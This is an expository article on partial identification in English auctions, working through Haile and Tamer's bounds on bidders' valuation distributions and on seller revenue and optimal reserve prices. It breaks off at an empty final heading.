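# Partial identification in auctions: bounding counterfactual outcomes with incomplete models

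## Why do bids alone not reveal what bidders would pay?

Partial identification is an approach in econometrics, the use of statistics to draw conclusions from economic data. Analysts who use it report every answer consistent with the data and a stated set of assumptions, usually a range rather than a single number. Haile and Tamer (2003), in *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, applied it to the most common kind of auction, the English auction, in which bidders call rising prices until nobody will go higher. A sizeable literature has followed. The seller in an English auction may set a reserve price, the lowest price at which she will sell, and usually also sets a minimum increment, Δ, the smallest amount by which a new bid must exceed the standing one.

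Suppose a seller has held many such auctions without a reserve price and wants to know how much she would have earned with a reserve of $50. Her records do not contain that figure. Economists call it a counterfactual, an outcome under rules other than those that produced the data. A reserve can raise or lower her revenue. If only one bidder is willing to pay $50, that bidder pays $50 instead of the lower price at which the last rival gave up. If no bidder is willing to pay $50, the seller keeps the object and earns nothing.

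How often each of these happens depends on the bidders' valuations. A valuation is the most a bidder would pay for the object. The valuation distribution, F, gives the share F(v) of valuations at or below any amount v. Most work on English auctions assumes independent private values, meaning that each bidder knows her own valuation and that valuations are independent draws from the same distribution.

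Whether a reserve price raises revenue depends on F, the distribution of valuations. Suppose there are two bidders, the seller has no use for the object, and the price is the lower of the two valuations, or the reserve if only one bidder can meet it. If valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the seller earns $33.33 on average without a reserve. With a reserve of $50, she fails to sell a quarter of the time but earns $41.67 on average. If valuations are instead spread evenly between $40 and $60, half of them are still below $50, and she again fails to sell a quarter of the time. But the reserve now lowers average revenue from $46.67 to $38.33, because prices without it were never far below $50. The seller therefore needs to know the whole distribution, not just the share of bidders who would pay $50. Haile and Tamer compare her to a monopolist choosing a price, with 1 − F(p), the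 share of bidders willing to pay at least p, as the demand curve.

The analyst has a record of bids. To infer the distribution of valuations F from them, she needs some account of how bidders with given valuations behave.

### The button auction model

The standard account is the button auction model, which goes back to Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber (1982). The price rises continuously and automatically, and each bidder holds down a button while she wants to stay in. Once she lets go, she cannot return. The auction ends when only one bidder remains, and she pays the price at which her last rival let go.

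A bidder in this game does best to release the button when the price reaches her valuation. If she releases it earlier, she may lose an object she could have won at a profit, and if she holds on longer, she may pay more than it is worth to her. This is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other bidders do. Every losing bid then equals the loser's valuation. Only the winner's valuation remains unknown, because the auction stops before the price reaches it.

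Order statistics make this precise. The order statistic i:n is the i-th lowest of n draws, so that v<sub>n:n</sub> is the highest of n valuations and v<sub>n−1:n</sub> the second highest. In the button auction model the price always ends at v<sub>n−1:n</sub>. With two bidders that is the lower valuation, v<sub>1:2</sub>, and since both valuations exceed v with probability [1 − F(v)]²,

Pr(v<sub>1:2</sub> ≤ v) = 1 − [1 − F(v)]².

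An analyst can reverse this calculation. If the losing bid is at or below $50 in 75 percent of auctions, then [1 − F(50)]² must be 0.25, so F(50) must be one half. The analyst can repeat this step at every price to recover all of F without assuming anything about its shape.

### What bidders do in an auction room

In most English auctions, unlike in the button auction model, people call out bids when they like and need not show whether they are still in. For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Carla value an item at $100, $80 and $60, and the minimum increment is $5. Ann opens at $20, Ben bids $30, and Ann jumps to $70 to end the auction sooner. Ben bids $75, Ann bids $80, and Ben stops because the next bid would have to be $85. Carla never bids because the price passed her valuation before she had any reason to, so the clerk records a bid of zero for her. An analyst who applies the button auction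 model to this record concludes that Ben's valuation is $75, which is $5 too low, and that Carla's is $0, which is $60 too low. A fourth bidder with a valuation of $40 who had bid $25 early on would rank above Carla in the record, despite valuing the item less.

This can happen even when everyone bids optimally. In one of Haile and Tamer's examples, the seller picks active bidders at random and asks each in turn to raise the standing bid by one increment or drop out. The best strategy is to accept whenever one's valuation exceeds the standing bid by at least that increment. Bidders who follow it may still finish with a highest bid far below their valuations, or with no bid at all, because the seller did not reach them in time.

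Haile and Tamer's data on US Forest Service sales of timber-harvesting contracts in Washington and Oregon between 1982 and 1990 provide some direct evidence of the mismatch. In the button auction model, the winner's price equals the last loser's exit price, so the top two bids should coincide. In the timber sales, the median gap between them was $309, and the median ratio of the gap to the minimum increment was about 15. In a tenth of the sales, the ratio was above 76. Forest Service officials also reported that jump bids were common. The gaps are small beside the median winning bid of $55,623, so the button auction model is a reasonable approximation for the top bids in these sales. It is probably worse for lower bids, because Haile and Tamer expect larger jumps to come earlier in the auction. A jump is riskiest near the end, when the bidder may win with it and pay too much.

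### Assuming less

The rules of most English auctions are too loose to determine a single realistic game with jumps and silent bidders, and a model that got the jumps right in one auction might get them wrong in another. Haile and Tamer therefore kept independent private values but replaced the model of bidding with two assumptions. Assumption 1 is that no bidder bids more than her valuation, since any bid in an English auction may win and bidding higher would risk a loss. Assumption 2 is that no bidder lets a rival win at a price she would be willing to beat, which is reasonable where everyone can hear the standing bid and has a chance to answer it before the sale closes.

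The two assumptions are weak in the sense that they hold both in the button auction model and in the bidding of Ann, Ben and Carla. The button auction model is complete, meaning that it predicts one distribution of bids for each valuation distribution. Assumptions 1 and 2 form an incomplete model. They allow many distributions of bids for the same valuation distribution because they don't specify who bids when or by how much anyone raises the price.

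Less obviously, different valuations can also produce the same bids. Haile and Tamer prove this with an example that has two bidders and no minimum increment. In every auction, one bid is zero, the lowest possible valuation, and the other varies from auction to auction. Such data could arise in two ways.

In one case, the two bidders' valuations follow some distribution F, and the bidder with the higher valuation wins by bidding exactly her rival's valuation. She has not bid above her own valuation, and the rival would gain nothing by bidding higher, so both assumptions hold. The winning bid is the lower valuation, v<sub>1:2</sub>, and its distribution is 1 − [1 − F(b)]².

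In the other, valuations follow a different distribution, F*, and the bidder with the higher valuation wins by bidding the whole of it. Both assumptions hold again. The winning bid is now the higher of two draws from F*, which is at or below b only if both draws are, so its distribution is F*(b)². The two stories produce identical bids whenever

F*(b) = √(1 − [1 − F(b)]²).

For any F there is an F* that satisfies this equation, and no amount of bidding data can tell the two apart.

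The two distributions can also be very far apart. Let F spread valuations evenly between $0 and $100, as in the seller's first calculation. Half of all valuations are at or below $50 under F, compared with 87 percent under F*, where the median valuation is about $13. The average winning bid is $33.33 in both cases. If the seller sets her reserve of $50, then under F she loses a quarter of her sales, but her average revenue rises to $41.67 at the prices assumed in that calculation. Under F* she loses three quarters of her sales. Since no bidder pays more than $100, her average revenue falls to at most $25, however the bidding goes.

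Neither story is very believable. The winner in the first seems to know her rival's valuation, and the winner in the second leaves herself no profit. Haile and Tamer use the stories to show what Assumptions 1 and 2 allow, not as equilibria of any game. The assumptions rule out neither story, so an analyst needs a further assumption about bidding to choose between F and F*. But the two assumptions do rule out a great deal. For instance, valuations that were all below $20 could not have produced winning bids of $70. The bounds turn such exclusions into an upper and a lower limit on F.

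### Identified sets and sharp bounds

In econometrics, the identified set is the collection of all valuation distributions, or all values of some quantity such as revenue, that are consistent with both the assumptions and the distribution of the data. If the set has a single member, the quantity is point identified. If it has several members but still rules out some possibilities, the quantity is partially identified. *Partial Identification in Econometrics* (Tamer 2010) explains that questions of identification assume an infinitely large sample. With data from more auctions of the same kind, the analyst could estimate the distribution of bids more precisely, but she still could not choose between F and F*.

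Charles Manski's work from 1989 onwards gave partial identification its modern form. Molinari (2020) opens her survey of the field, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, with one of his early examples, which is about homelessness. Researchers interview a sample of homeless people and return six months later to see how many have a home, but they can find only some of them. Suppose they find 70 percent, and 40 percent of those have a home, which is 28 percent of the original sample. The missing 30 percent might all still be homeless, or might all be housed, so the true share lies between 28 and 58 percent. Many researchers would assume that the people they lost resemble the people they found, and report 40 percent. That assumption may be right, but the data cannot confirm it.

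The range from 28 to 58 percent is sharp, meaning that it uses all the information in the data and the assumptions, so every value inside it could be the truth. A range from 20 to 70 percent would also be correct, but it would not be sharp, because it includes values that the data exclude. The sharp range is still wide, as sharp bounds are whenever the data and assumptions contain little information. Bounds that do not use all the information can still be narrow enough to be useful. Haile and Tamer left open whether their bounds on F were sharp, but the bounds were narrow in the timber data.

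Tamer traces partial identification back before Manski to Ragnar Frisch, who showed in 1934 that when both variables in a regression are measured with error, the data confine the true slope to an interval, which he called the "possibility set". Few economists took this up for decades. Marc Nerlove, reviewing similar work on production functions in 1965, called the method's lack of unique estimates a "fundamental defect". Tamer does not find this complaint very convincing, partly because ordinary estimates come with confidence intervals and so are not really single numbers either.

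Manski's example starts from missing data, whereas an auction may have a complete record of bids but an incomplete theory. That version of the problem comes from the study of games with more than one equilibrium, an equilibrium being a set of strategies from which no player would gain by departing alone. Jovanovic (1989), in *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, examined what such games imply for data. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, studied two players who each choose between two actions, such as two firms deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only one. Theory predicts that exactly one firm enters, but not which one. Economists had usually resolved the ambiguity by adding an assumption, for example that the more profitable firm moves first. Tamer treated the model as incomplete and asked what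 could be learned without such an assumption. In the later version of the method, as Molinari describes it, the observed frequency of an outcome can be no lower than the probability that it is the only equilibrium, and no higher than the probability that it is one of the equilibria. Assumptions 1 and 2 have the same structure, because they permit a set of bids for each set of valuations and give no rule for choosing among them.

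The case for accepting a range where a single number is available rests on Manski's law of decreasing credibility, the principle that conclusions become less believable as an analyst assumes more. Strong enough assumptions can produce certainty from almost any data. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, Manski applies this point to economists who estimate a fully specified model and then use it to compute the best policy, as a seller does when she derives a reserve price from the button auction model. The law does not imply that a strong assumption is false. Tamer advises reporting several estimates, each with the assumptions behind it, so that readers can see how much a conclusion depends on an assumption they may not share.

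## How do two assumptions about bidding bound the valuation distribution?

Suppose an analyst has records of many auctions, each with two bidders and no minimum increment. The winning bid is at or below $100 in 36 percent of the auctions, and the losing bid is at or below $100 in 51 percent. She wants to know F(100), the share of valuations at or below $100.

Assumptions 1 and 2 give rough bounds on F(100), the share of bidders whose valuations are at or below $100. By Assumption 1, these bidders never bid more than $100. Since 43.5 percent of all bids, winning and losing, are at or below $100, F(100) is at most 0.435. By Assumption 2, a loser would have beaten any winning bid below her valuation. So in the 36 percent of auctions where the winning bid is at or below $100, the loser's valuation is also at or below $100. Those losers make up 18 percent of all bidders, so F(100) is at least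 0.18.

The range from 0.18 to 0.435 is correct but wide. Haile and Tamer narrow it to between 0.20 and 0.30 by comparing bids with valuations by rank rather than bidder by bidder. They use the same two assumptions, together with the independence of valuations.

### Comparing bids and valuations by rank

In an auction with n bidders, let b<sub>i:n</sub> be the i-th lowest bid and v<sub>i:n</sub> the i-th lowest valuation. A bidder's bid here means the highest price she offered, and a silent bidder's bid is zero, or the reserve price if there was one. The bid and the valuation of a given rank need not belong to the same person. Call the fourth bidder in the earlier example with Ann, Ben and Carla Dan. The ranking then looks like this:

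| Rank | Bid | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | $0 (Carla) | $40 (Dan) |
| 2 | $25 (Dan) | $60 (Carla) |
| 3 | $75 (Ben) | $80 (Ben) |
| 4 (highest) | $80 (Ann) | $100 (Ann) |

Assumption 1 implies that no bid in the table can exceed the valuation beside it, even when the two belong to different people. To see why, suppose the second-lowest bid were above the second-lowest valuation, $60. Three bids would then be above $60. But only Ann and Ben have valuations above $60, so at least one of those three bids would come from someone bidding more than her valuation. The same count works at any rank. If b<sub>i:n</sub> were above v<sub>i:n</sub>, then n − i + 1 bids would be above v<sub>i:n</sub>, but at most n − i valuations are. Therefore

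b<sub>i:n</sub> ≤ v<sub>i:n</sub> for every rank i.

Assumption 2 limits valuations from the other side. A loser whose valuation exceeded the winning bid by more than Δ could have topped it and still made a profit. So every loser's valuation is at or below b<sub>n:n</sub> + Δ, and at most one bidder, the winner, can have a valuation above that amount. The second-highest valuation must then be at or below it:

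v<sub>n−1:n</sub> ≤ b<sub>n:n</sub> + Δ.

In the table, Ann won at $80 and the increment was $5, so Ben, Carla and Dan must each value the item at $85 or less. Assumption 2 gives only one useful inequality per auction, the upper bound on the second-highest valuation, because the lower valuations are below that bound anyway. It puts no limit on the highest valuation, so Ann might value the item at $100 or at $10,000.

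Molinari combines the two results into the set of bids that are possible for given valuations. For the four valuations in the table, the highest bid can be anywhere from $75 to $100. Each of the other three bids can be anywhere from zero up to the valuation of the same rank, provided the bids stay in order.

This set is large because the two proofs use only each bidder's final bid, so it does not matter whether the price rose smoothly or in jumps. Carla never bid, and her recorded bid of zero satisfies the first inequality whatever her valuation, so it makes the data less informative but not misleading. The assumptions even allow the item to go to someone who values it slightly less than another bidder does. If Ben had valued the item at $84 and Ann at $82, Ann would still have won at $80, because Ben would have had to bid $85 to beat her.

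The assumptions also do not require bidders to play any particular equilibrium. The button auction has many symmetric equilibria besides the one in which everyone stays in up to her valuation, and Haile and Tamer note that all of them satisfy both assumptions. Chesher and Rosen (2017), in *Incomplete English Auction Models with Heterogeneity*, add that the assumptions do not restrict what bidders know or believe about their rivals' valuations or strategies.

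### From ranks to the valuation distribution

To extend these inequalities from single auctions to many, let G<sub>i:n</sub>(v) be the share of auctions with n bidders in which the i-th lowest bid is at or below v. The analyst can compute this share from her records. Let F<sub>i:n</sub>(v) be the corresponding probability for the i-th lowest valuation, which she cannot observe.

Whenever the i-th lowest valuation is at or below v, so is the i-th lowest bid. The bid must therefore be at or below v at least as often:

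F<sub>i:n</sub>(v) ≤ G<sub>i:n</sub>(v).

Likewise, whenever the winning bid plus Δ is at or below v, so is the second-highest valuation. The winning bid plus Δ is at or below v exactly when the winning bid is at or below v − Δ, so

G<sub>n:n</sub>(v − Δ) ≤ F<sub>n−1:n</sub>(v).

So far the argument has used only the two assumptions about behaviour. Chesher and Rosen derive the same rank inequalities without assuming independence, and the inequalities hold however valuations are correlated.

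Independence comes in when the analyst moves from the distribution of a ranked valuation to F itself. The i-th lowest valuation is at or below v exactly when at least i of the n valuations are. Each valuation is at or below v with probability F(v). If valuations are independent, the number at or below v behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, which gives

F<sub>i:n</sub>(v) = Σ<sub>j=i,…,n</sub> [n! / (j!(n − j)!)] F(v)<sup>j</sup> [1 − F(v)]<sup>n−j</sup>.

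The right-hand side rises continuously from 0 to 1 as F(v) does, because the more likely each valuation is to be at or below v, the more likely it is that at least i of them are. Each value of F<sub>i:n</sub>(v) therefore corresponds to exactly one value of F(v), so the analyst can invert the formula. Haile and Tamer write the inverse as φ(H; i, n), the value of F(v) at which the i-th lowest of n valuations is at or below v with probability H.

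For the highest valuation, φ(H; n, n) is H<sup>1/n</sup>, and for the lowest, φ(H; 1, n) is 1 − (1 − H)<sup>1/n</sup>. The formulas for the ranks in between are usually more complicated, but Molinari points out that φ is a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters i and n − i + 1, which standard statistical software can calculate.

Without independence, this step fails. If two bidders always had the same valuation, the lower valuation would be at or below v with probability F(v), not 1 − [1 − F(v)]². *Empirical Models of Auctions* (Athey and Haile, 2006) calls independence the key assumption for this reason.

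The analyst also has to know n, the number of bidders. Suppose the second-highest valuation is at or below $100 in half of all auctions. Then 29 percent of valuations are at or below $100 if each auction has two bidders, but about 92 percent are if each has 22. The count must include silent bidders such as Carla. The Forest Service had such a count for its timber sales because bidders had to register and pay a deposit beforehand. With the count, Haile and Tamer's method works even if the analyst has only the top two bids from each auction, although the analyst then has fewer upper bounds to choose from.

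### The two theorems

Since φ rises with H, applying it to both sides of an inequality does not change the direction. The rank inequality from Assumption 1 becomes

F(v) ≤ φ(G<sub>i:n</sub>(v); i, n).

This is a separate upper limit on F(v) for every rank i and every number of bidders n in the data. All of them are correct, so the analyst can keep the lowest. Haile and Tamer's Theorem 1 is

F(v) ≤ F<sub>U</sub>(v) = min<sub>i,n</sub> φ(G<sub>i:n</sub>(v); i, n).

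Assumption 2 gives one lower limit for each number of bidders, and the analyst keeps the highest. This is Theorem 2:

F(v) ≥ F<sub>L</sub>(v) = max<sub>n</sub> φ(G<sub>n:n</sub>(v − Δ); n − 1, n).

If the auctions have between two and six bidders, the minimum is over 20 upper limits and the maximum is over five lower ones. The most informative limit depends on how close the bids of each rank come to the valuations of the same rank. The two assumptions do not determine this, and the most informative limit can change from one v to the next. Repeating the calculation at every v gives two curves with F between them. These bounds are pointwise, which means they limit F(v) at each v separately.

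If the recorded auctions had a reserve price, people unwilling to pay it do not appear in the data. F is then the distribution of valuations among bidders willing to pay the reserve, and the bounds apply to that distribution.

### Two bidders at $100

The analyst with two-bidder auctions can now improve on her first answer. For the lower bound, she uses the share of winning bids at or below $100, which is 36 percent. The lower of the two valuations must be at or below $100 at least that often, so both valuations are above $100 in at most 64 percent of auctions. Since valuations are independent, each one is above $100 with probability at most √0.64 = 0.80, so F(100) is at least 0.20.

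She has two candidates for the upper bound. The higher valuation is at or below $100 in at most 36 percent of auctions, which makes F(100) at most √0.36, or 0.60. The lower valuation is at or below $100 in at most 51 percent, which makes F(100) at most 1 − √0.49, or 0.30. She uses the smaller one, so F(100) lies between 0.20 and 0.30.

Most of the improvement comes from the losing bids. F(100) cannot be 0.60, for example, because both valuations would then be above $100 in only 16 percent of auctions, while both bids are above $100 in 49 percent. In the earlier example of two distributions, F and F*, that no data could tell apart, one of the two bids was always zero and therefore uninformative. The winning bid alone gives a lower bound of 1 − √(1 − G<sub>2:2</sub>(v)) and an upper bound of √G<sub>2:2</sub>(v). These two curves are F and F*, so the two bidding behaviors assumed in that example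 were the extreme cases that Assumptions 1 and 2 allow.

Auctions with other numbers of bidders can narrow the range further. Suppose the analyst also has auctions with three bidders, and the winning bid is at or below $100 in 15.6 percent of them. The second-highest of three valuations is at or below v with probability 3F(v)² − 2F(v)³, which equals 0.156 when F(v) is 0.25, so her lower bound rises from 0.20 to 0.25. This requires valuations to have the same distribution in both kinds of auction. If bidders with higher valuations tend to enter auctions with more bidders, she must calculate the bounds separately for each number of bidders.

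A minimum increment widens the range. With an increment of $5, the lower bound in the two-bidder auctions depends on the share of winning bids at or below $95 instead of $100. If that share is 33 percent, the lower bound falls from 0.20 to 0.18. The upper bound does not change, because Assumption 1 does not involve the increment.

### When the button auction model is true

In the button auction model there is no increment, and the top two bids both equal the second-highest valuation:

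b<sub>n−1:n</sub> = v<sub>n−1:n</sub> = b<sub>n:n</sub>.

The second-highest bid then has the same distribution as the second-highest valuation, so applying φ to that distribution gives F(v) exactly. This is one of the upper limits in Theorem 1, and none of the others can be below F(v), so the upper bound equals F(v). The lower bound equals F(v) too, because it applies the same φ to the distribution of the winning bid, which is the same as that of the second-highest valuation.

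In the two-bidder data the range does not shrink to a single value, because 51 percent of losing bids but only 36 percent of winning bids are at or below $100. An analyst who assumed the button auction model anyway could take the winning bid to be the lower valuation, which gives an F(100) of 0.20, or the losing bid, which gives 0.30. These are the two ends of Haile and Tamer's range. The gap between them is evidence against the model, because both calculations would give the same answer if the model were true.

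Haile and Tamer conclude that, in a sense, an analyst loses nothing by assuming less. With unlimited data, the two bounds differ only when the data contradict the button auction model, and in that case the model's single number is unreliable. In a finite sample, estimates of the two bounds can differ, or even cross, by chance.

The bounds can also collapse to a single distribution when the button auction model is false. In Haile and Tamer's example, the seller picks two bidders at random to compete in a two-person button auction. Whenever one drops out, the seller replaces her with another bidder willing to take part at the current price, until no replacements are left. The price ends at the second-highest valuation, so the bounds give F exactly. But the button auction model does not fit, because some bidders never get a chance to bid.

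### When the bounds cross

If Assumptions 1 and 2 hold and valuations are independent draws from F, then F lies between the bounds, so the lower bound can never be above the upper one. The model can therefore be refuted even though it is incomplete. If the bounds cross at some v even with unlimited data, no valuation distribution fits both the data and the assumptions, so at least one assumption must be false.

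An analyst cannot tell from crossed bounds which assumption failed, and the bidders may have done nothing unusual. Suppose the analyst pools equal numbers of small and large timber tract sales, each with three bidders. Every bidder values a small tract at less than $100 and a large one at more than $100, and everyone bids as in the button auction model. All three bids are then below $100 in half of the auctions and above $100 in the other half. In the pooled data, F(100) is one half.

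The winning bid gives a lower bound of 0.50, which is correct. But the lowest bid gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.5<sup>1/3</sup>, or 0.21. If valuations were independent and half of them were below $100, the lowest of three would be below $100 in seven auctions out of eight. Here the valuations in each auction are either all low or all high, so the lowest is below $100 in only half of the auctions. The bounds crossed because pooling the tracts made valuations correlated, even though the bidders obeyed both behavioural assumptions.

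Haile and Tamer list several causes of such correlation, including differences between objects that the analyst cannot see and information about the object's value that matters to every bidder. They found in simulations and field data that these can make the bounds cross, but they did not develop a formal test. The bounds can also cross when a behavioural assumption fails. In *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions*, Kim, Kim and Pal (2026) simulated sales in which bidders could wait for a later auction, so Assumption 2 need not hold. Haile and Tamer's bounds crossed in these simulations.

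Bounds that do not cross are much weaker evidence, since false assumptions can easily produce them. With two-bidder auctions alone, the bounds cannot cross however badly the assumptions fail, because the lower bound comes from the winning bid, the more useful upper bound usually comes from the losing bid, and a losing bid is never above a winning one. The check is informative only when the analyst can compare more ranks, or auctions with different numbers of bidders.

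### Objects that differ

Calculating the bounds separately for small and large timber tracts fixes the problem caused by pooling them, because valuations are independent within each group. Both bounds on F(100) are 1 for small tracts, where every bid is below $100, and 0 for large tracts.

The same approach works for any recorded characteristic of the object. The analyst assumes that valuations are independent among auctions with the same characteristics x. She replaces each G<sub>i:n</sub>(v) with G<sub>i:n</sub>(v | x), the share among auctions with those characteristics, and both theorems give bounds on F(v | x), the valuation distribution for such objects. Few tracts have the same volume of timber, so Haile and Tamer use a standard smoothing method that gives more weight to auctions of similar tracts. Valuations are still correlated if bidders can see characteristics that the records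 omit.

An analyst may also want to know how much a characteristic adds to valuations. The upper bound on F(v | x) gives the lowest average valuation consistent with the data, and the lower bound gives the highest. Suppose the average lies between $40 and $50 for small tracts and between $60 and $80 for large ones. Then large tracts are worth between $10 and $40 more on average.

If the analyst assumes that average valuations rise in a straight line with timber volume, she can rule out every line that falls outside the permitted range at any volume. Haile and Tamer point out that this can bound the effect of a characteristic quite tightly even where the bounds on F are wide, because a single line has to fit the ranges at every volume.

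## What do the bounds say about reserve prices and revenue?

The seller who wondered about a $50 reserve now has an upper and a lower bound on F. She can use them to bound the revenue from any given reserve, because revenue at a fixed reserve rises when valuations rise. Finding the revenue-maximizing reserve is harder, because it can fall when valuations rise.

### Revenue at a fixed reserve

Suppose that n bidders take part, the seller has no use for the object, and the price is the second-highest valuation, or the reserve r if only one bidder will pay it. Suzdaltsev (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Pricing in Independent Private Value Auctions*, gives a formula for average revenue, which in this case becomes

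R(r) = r[1 − F(r)<sup>n</sup>] + ∫<sub>r</sub><sup>∞</sup> Pr(v<sub>n−1:n</sub> > v) dv.

The probability that at least one bidder is willing to pay r is 1 − F(r)<sup>n</sup>, and in that case the seller receives at least r. The integral adds the average amount by which the second-highest valuation exceeds r. With independent valuations, the probability inside the integral is 1 − nF(v)<sup>n−1</sup> + (n − 1)F(v)<sup>n</sup>.

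Both parts shrink as F grows, because a larger F means more bidders with low valuations. The upper bound F<sub>U</sub> therefore gives the lowest revenue the seller could earn at that reserve, and the lower bound F<sub>L</sub> gives the highest.

For example, suppose there are two bidders, nobody values the object above $100, and F(p) is at least 0.9 times p/100 and at most 1.1 times p/100 (or 1, if that is smaller). Between 45 and 55 percent of valuations are then at or below $50. In the seller's first example, valuations were spread evenly between $0 and $100, which is in the middle of these bounds, and she earned $33.33 without a reserve and $41.67 with a reserve of $50. If she knows only the bounds, her revenue is between $30.30 and $37.00 without a reserve, and between $37.64 and $46.00 with the $50 reserve, according to the formula.

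These two ranges do not overlap, so the $50 reserve is better whatever F is. Subtracting one range from the other would put the seller's gain between $0.64 and $15.70, but that range is too wide because it compares revenues under different valuation distributions. The same bidders would face either rule, so the same F must apply to both. The gain is smallest, at $4.00, when F follows the lower bound up to $50 and then jumps to the upper bound. Bidders below $50 then have valuations as high as the bounds allow, which raises revenue in an auction with no reserve, and as few bidders as possible are willing to pay more than $50. A similar calculation gives a largest possible gain of $11.86.

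### The best reserve

Let v<sub>0</sub> be the seller's own value for the object. A slightly higher reserve earns a little more if exactly one bidder is willing to pay it, and loses the sale if the highest valuation is right at the old reserve. In both situations the other n − 1 bidders have valuations below the reserve, so adding bidders changes the likely gain and the likely loss in the same proportion. The best reserve therefore doesn't depend on n. It is the price a monopolist would charge a single buyer, which maximizes

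π(p) = (p − v<sub>0</sub>)[1 − F(p)].

Haile and Tamer point out that a monopolist's best price need not rise when demand does. If valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and v<sub>0</sub> = 0, the best reserve is $50. If everyone who valued the object at less than $45 then comes to value it at exactly $45, the best reserve drops to $45 even though no valuation has fallen, because the seller can now sell every time at that price.

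The true best reserve therefore need not lie between the best reserves under the two bounds. In the example with the 10 percent bounds, the best reserves under F<sub>U</sub> and F<sub>L</sub> are $45.45 and $55.56, but some distributions between the bounds have a best reserve well outside that range. The seller also cannot directly use the usual condition for the best reserve, p = v<sub>0</sub> + [1 − F(p)]/f(p), because it depends on f, the slope of F, and a curve between two bounds can be steep or flat at any given point.

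Haile and Tamer get around this by bounding profit instead of slopes. The bounds on F give two profit curves,

π<sub>1</sub>(p) = (p − v<sub>0</sub>)[1 − F<sub>U</sub>(p)] and π<sub>2</sub>(p) = (p − v<sub>0</sub>)[1 − F<sub>L</sub>(p)],

and the true profit curve lies between them. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the price at which the lower curve, π<sub>1</sub>, peaks, and π<sub>1</sub>* the height of that peak. The seller can earn at least π<sub>1</sub>* by charging p<sub>1</sub>, so the best price must earn at least that much too. But no price can earn more than the upper curve, π<sub>2</sub>, allows. Any price at which π<sub>2</sub> is below π<sub>1</sub>* therefore cannot be the best one. Moving left from p<sub>1</sub>, the seller reaches a price p<sub>L</sub> at which the upper curve has dropped to π<sub>1</sub>*. Moving right, she reaches another, p<sub>U</sub>. Haile and Tamer's Theorem 4 is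 that the best reserve lies between p<sub>L</sub> and p<sub>U</sub>.

In the example, with prices in units of $100, the lower curve is p(1 − 1.1p), which peaks at a profit of 0.2273 when p = 0.4545. The upper curve, p(1 − 0.9p), equals 0.2273 at p = 0.319 and p = 0.792, so the best reserve can be anywhere from about $32 to $79.

The theorem also needs Assumption 3, that the true profit curve is strictly pseudo-concave. This means that the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, with zero slope only at the peak. Without the assumption, the upper curve might drop to π<sub>1</sub>* at p<sub>L</sub> and then rise again further left, and the true curve might have a second, higher peak there. Assumption 3 is weaker than Myerson's regularity condition, the standard one in auction theory, which requires p − [1 − F(p)]/f(p) to increase with p. Haile and Tamer also assume here that F is smooth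 and strictly increasing, which they did not need for the bounds on F.

The bounds on F alone cannot rule out any price in the interval as the most profitable. In the example, the distribution F(p) = 1 − 0.2273/p for prices between 0.319 and 0.792 lies within the bounds. It makes every price in the interval equally profitable, because the gain from a higher price exactly offsets the loss of buyers. A slight change to this distribution makes any chosen price in the interval the single best one. Haile and Tamer prove that a similar construction always works, so p<sub>L</sub> and p<sub>U</sub> are sharp given F<sub>U</sub> and F<sub>L</sub>. They may not be sharp given the bids themselves, because the full record of bids might rule out some distributions between F<sub>U</sub> and F<sub>L</sub>.

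The interval from $32 to $79 is very wide for bounds that were within 10 percent of p/100. Profit curves are nearly flat around their peaks, so a small difference in height corresponds to a large difference in price. Even if the bounds were within 1 percent, the best reserve could be anywhere from $43.40 to $57.61, an interval about 30 percent as wide. The flatness also means that choosing the wrong reserve loses little profit once the bounds are narrow. With the 1 percent bounds, any reserve in the interval earns within $1.50 of the best one, whereas with the 10 percent bounds, a reserve of $79 could earn about $26 less.

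If the recorded auctions had a reserve, the analyst sees only bidders willing to pay it. Leaving out the others multiplies π(p) by the same constant at every price above the recorded reserve, so a peak above that reserve does not move. If the recorded reserve was too high, the calculation returns the recorded reserve. An interval that lies entirely above the recorded reserve is therefore evidence that the seller set it too low.

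### Where equilibrium returns

The revenue figures so far are calculated on the assumption that the winner pays the second-highest valuation or the reserve, whichever is higher. Assumptions 1 and 2 do not guarantee this. If there is no minimum increment, they imply only that she pays at least that much and no more than her own valuation.

The lower revenue figures therefore need only the two assumptions, as long as these still hold under the new reserve. In the example, a $50 reserve would earn at least $37.64, however bidders behave within those limits. The upper figure of $46.00 is less secure, because the seller could earn as much as $66.25 if every winner bid her whole valuation. The seller also could not work out the best reserve, since the amount by which winners overpay might change with the reserve.

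Haile and Tamer fill this gap with the revenue equivalence theorem, which Roger Myerson proved in 1981. It applies to auctions with independent private values in which bidding is voluntary and bidders are in equilibrium. Two such auctions earn the same average revenue if the object always goes to the same bidder in both and a bidder with the lowest possible valuation has the same expected profit.

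The theorem holds because a bidder can always imitate someone with a slightly lower valuation. In equilibrium, a bidder who values the object at $80 must do at least as well as she would by bidding like someone who values it at $79. The same reasoning at every valuation ties each bidder's expected profit to how often bidders with lower valuations win. Who wins therefore determines the bidders' average profits, and the seller gets what is left.

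Haile and Tamer's Lemma 4 applies the theorem to an English auction with reserve r and no minimum increment. Under Assumptions 1 and 2, the bidder with the highest valuation wins the object if that valuation exceeds r, and a bidder with the lowest possible valuation earns nothing. Both statements are also true of a second-price sealed-bid auction, in which each bidder submits one secret bid and the winner pays the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is higher. Bidders in that auction do best by bidding their valuations, which gives the revenue formula above, so by the theorem the English auction must earn the same revenue on average. The analyst does not have to know which equilibrium the bidders play or how often they make jump bids.

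Still, equilibrium is a large assumption to add after bounding F without it, and it fits awkwardly with those bounds. If the recorded auctions also had no increment and their bidders were also in equilibrium, Lemma 4 would apply to them too. The winning bid could never be below the second-highest valuation and would equal it on average, so the two would have to be equal in every auction. The analyst could then recover F exactly from the winning bids. If she instead reports a wide range for F and uses Lemma 4 to predict revenue, she is trusting equilibrium more in future auctions than in past ones.

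She can avoid this if the seller is willing to change the format. Haile and Tamer note that, under Myerson's regularity condition, a second-price sealed-bid auction with the best reserve earns at least as much as any other way of selling the object. Bidding one's valuation is a dominant strategy in that format, so the prediction would not depend on bidders correctly guessing what their rivals will do.

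### Choosing one reserve

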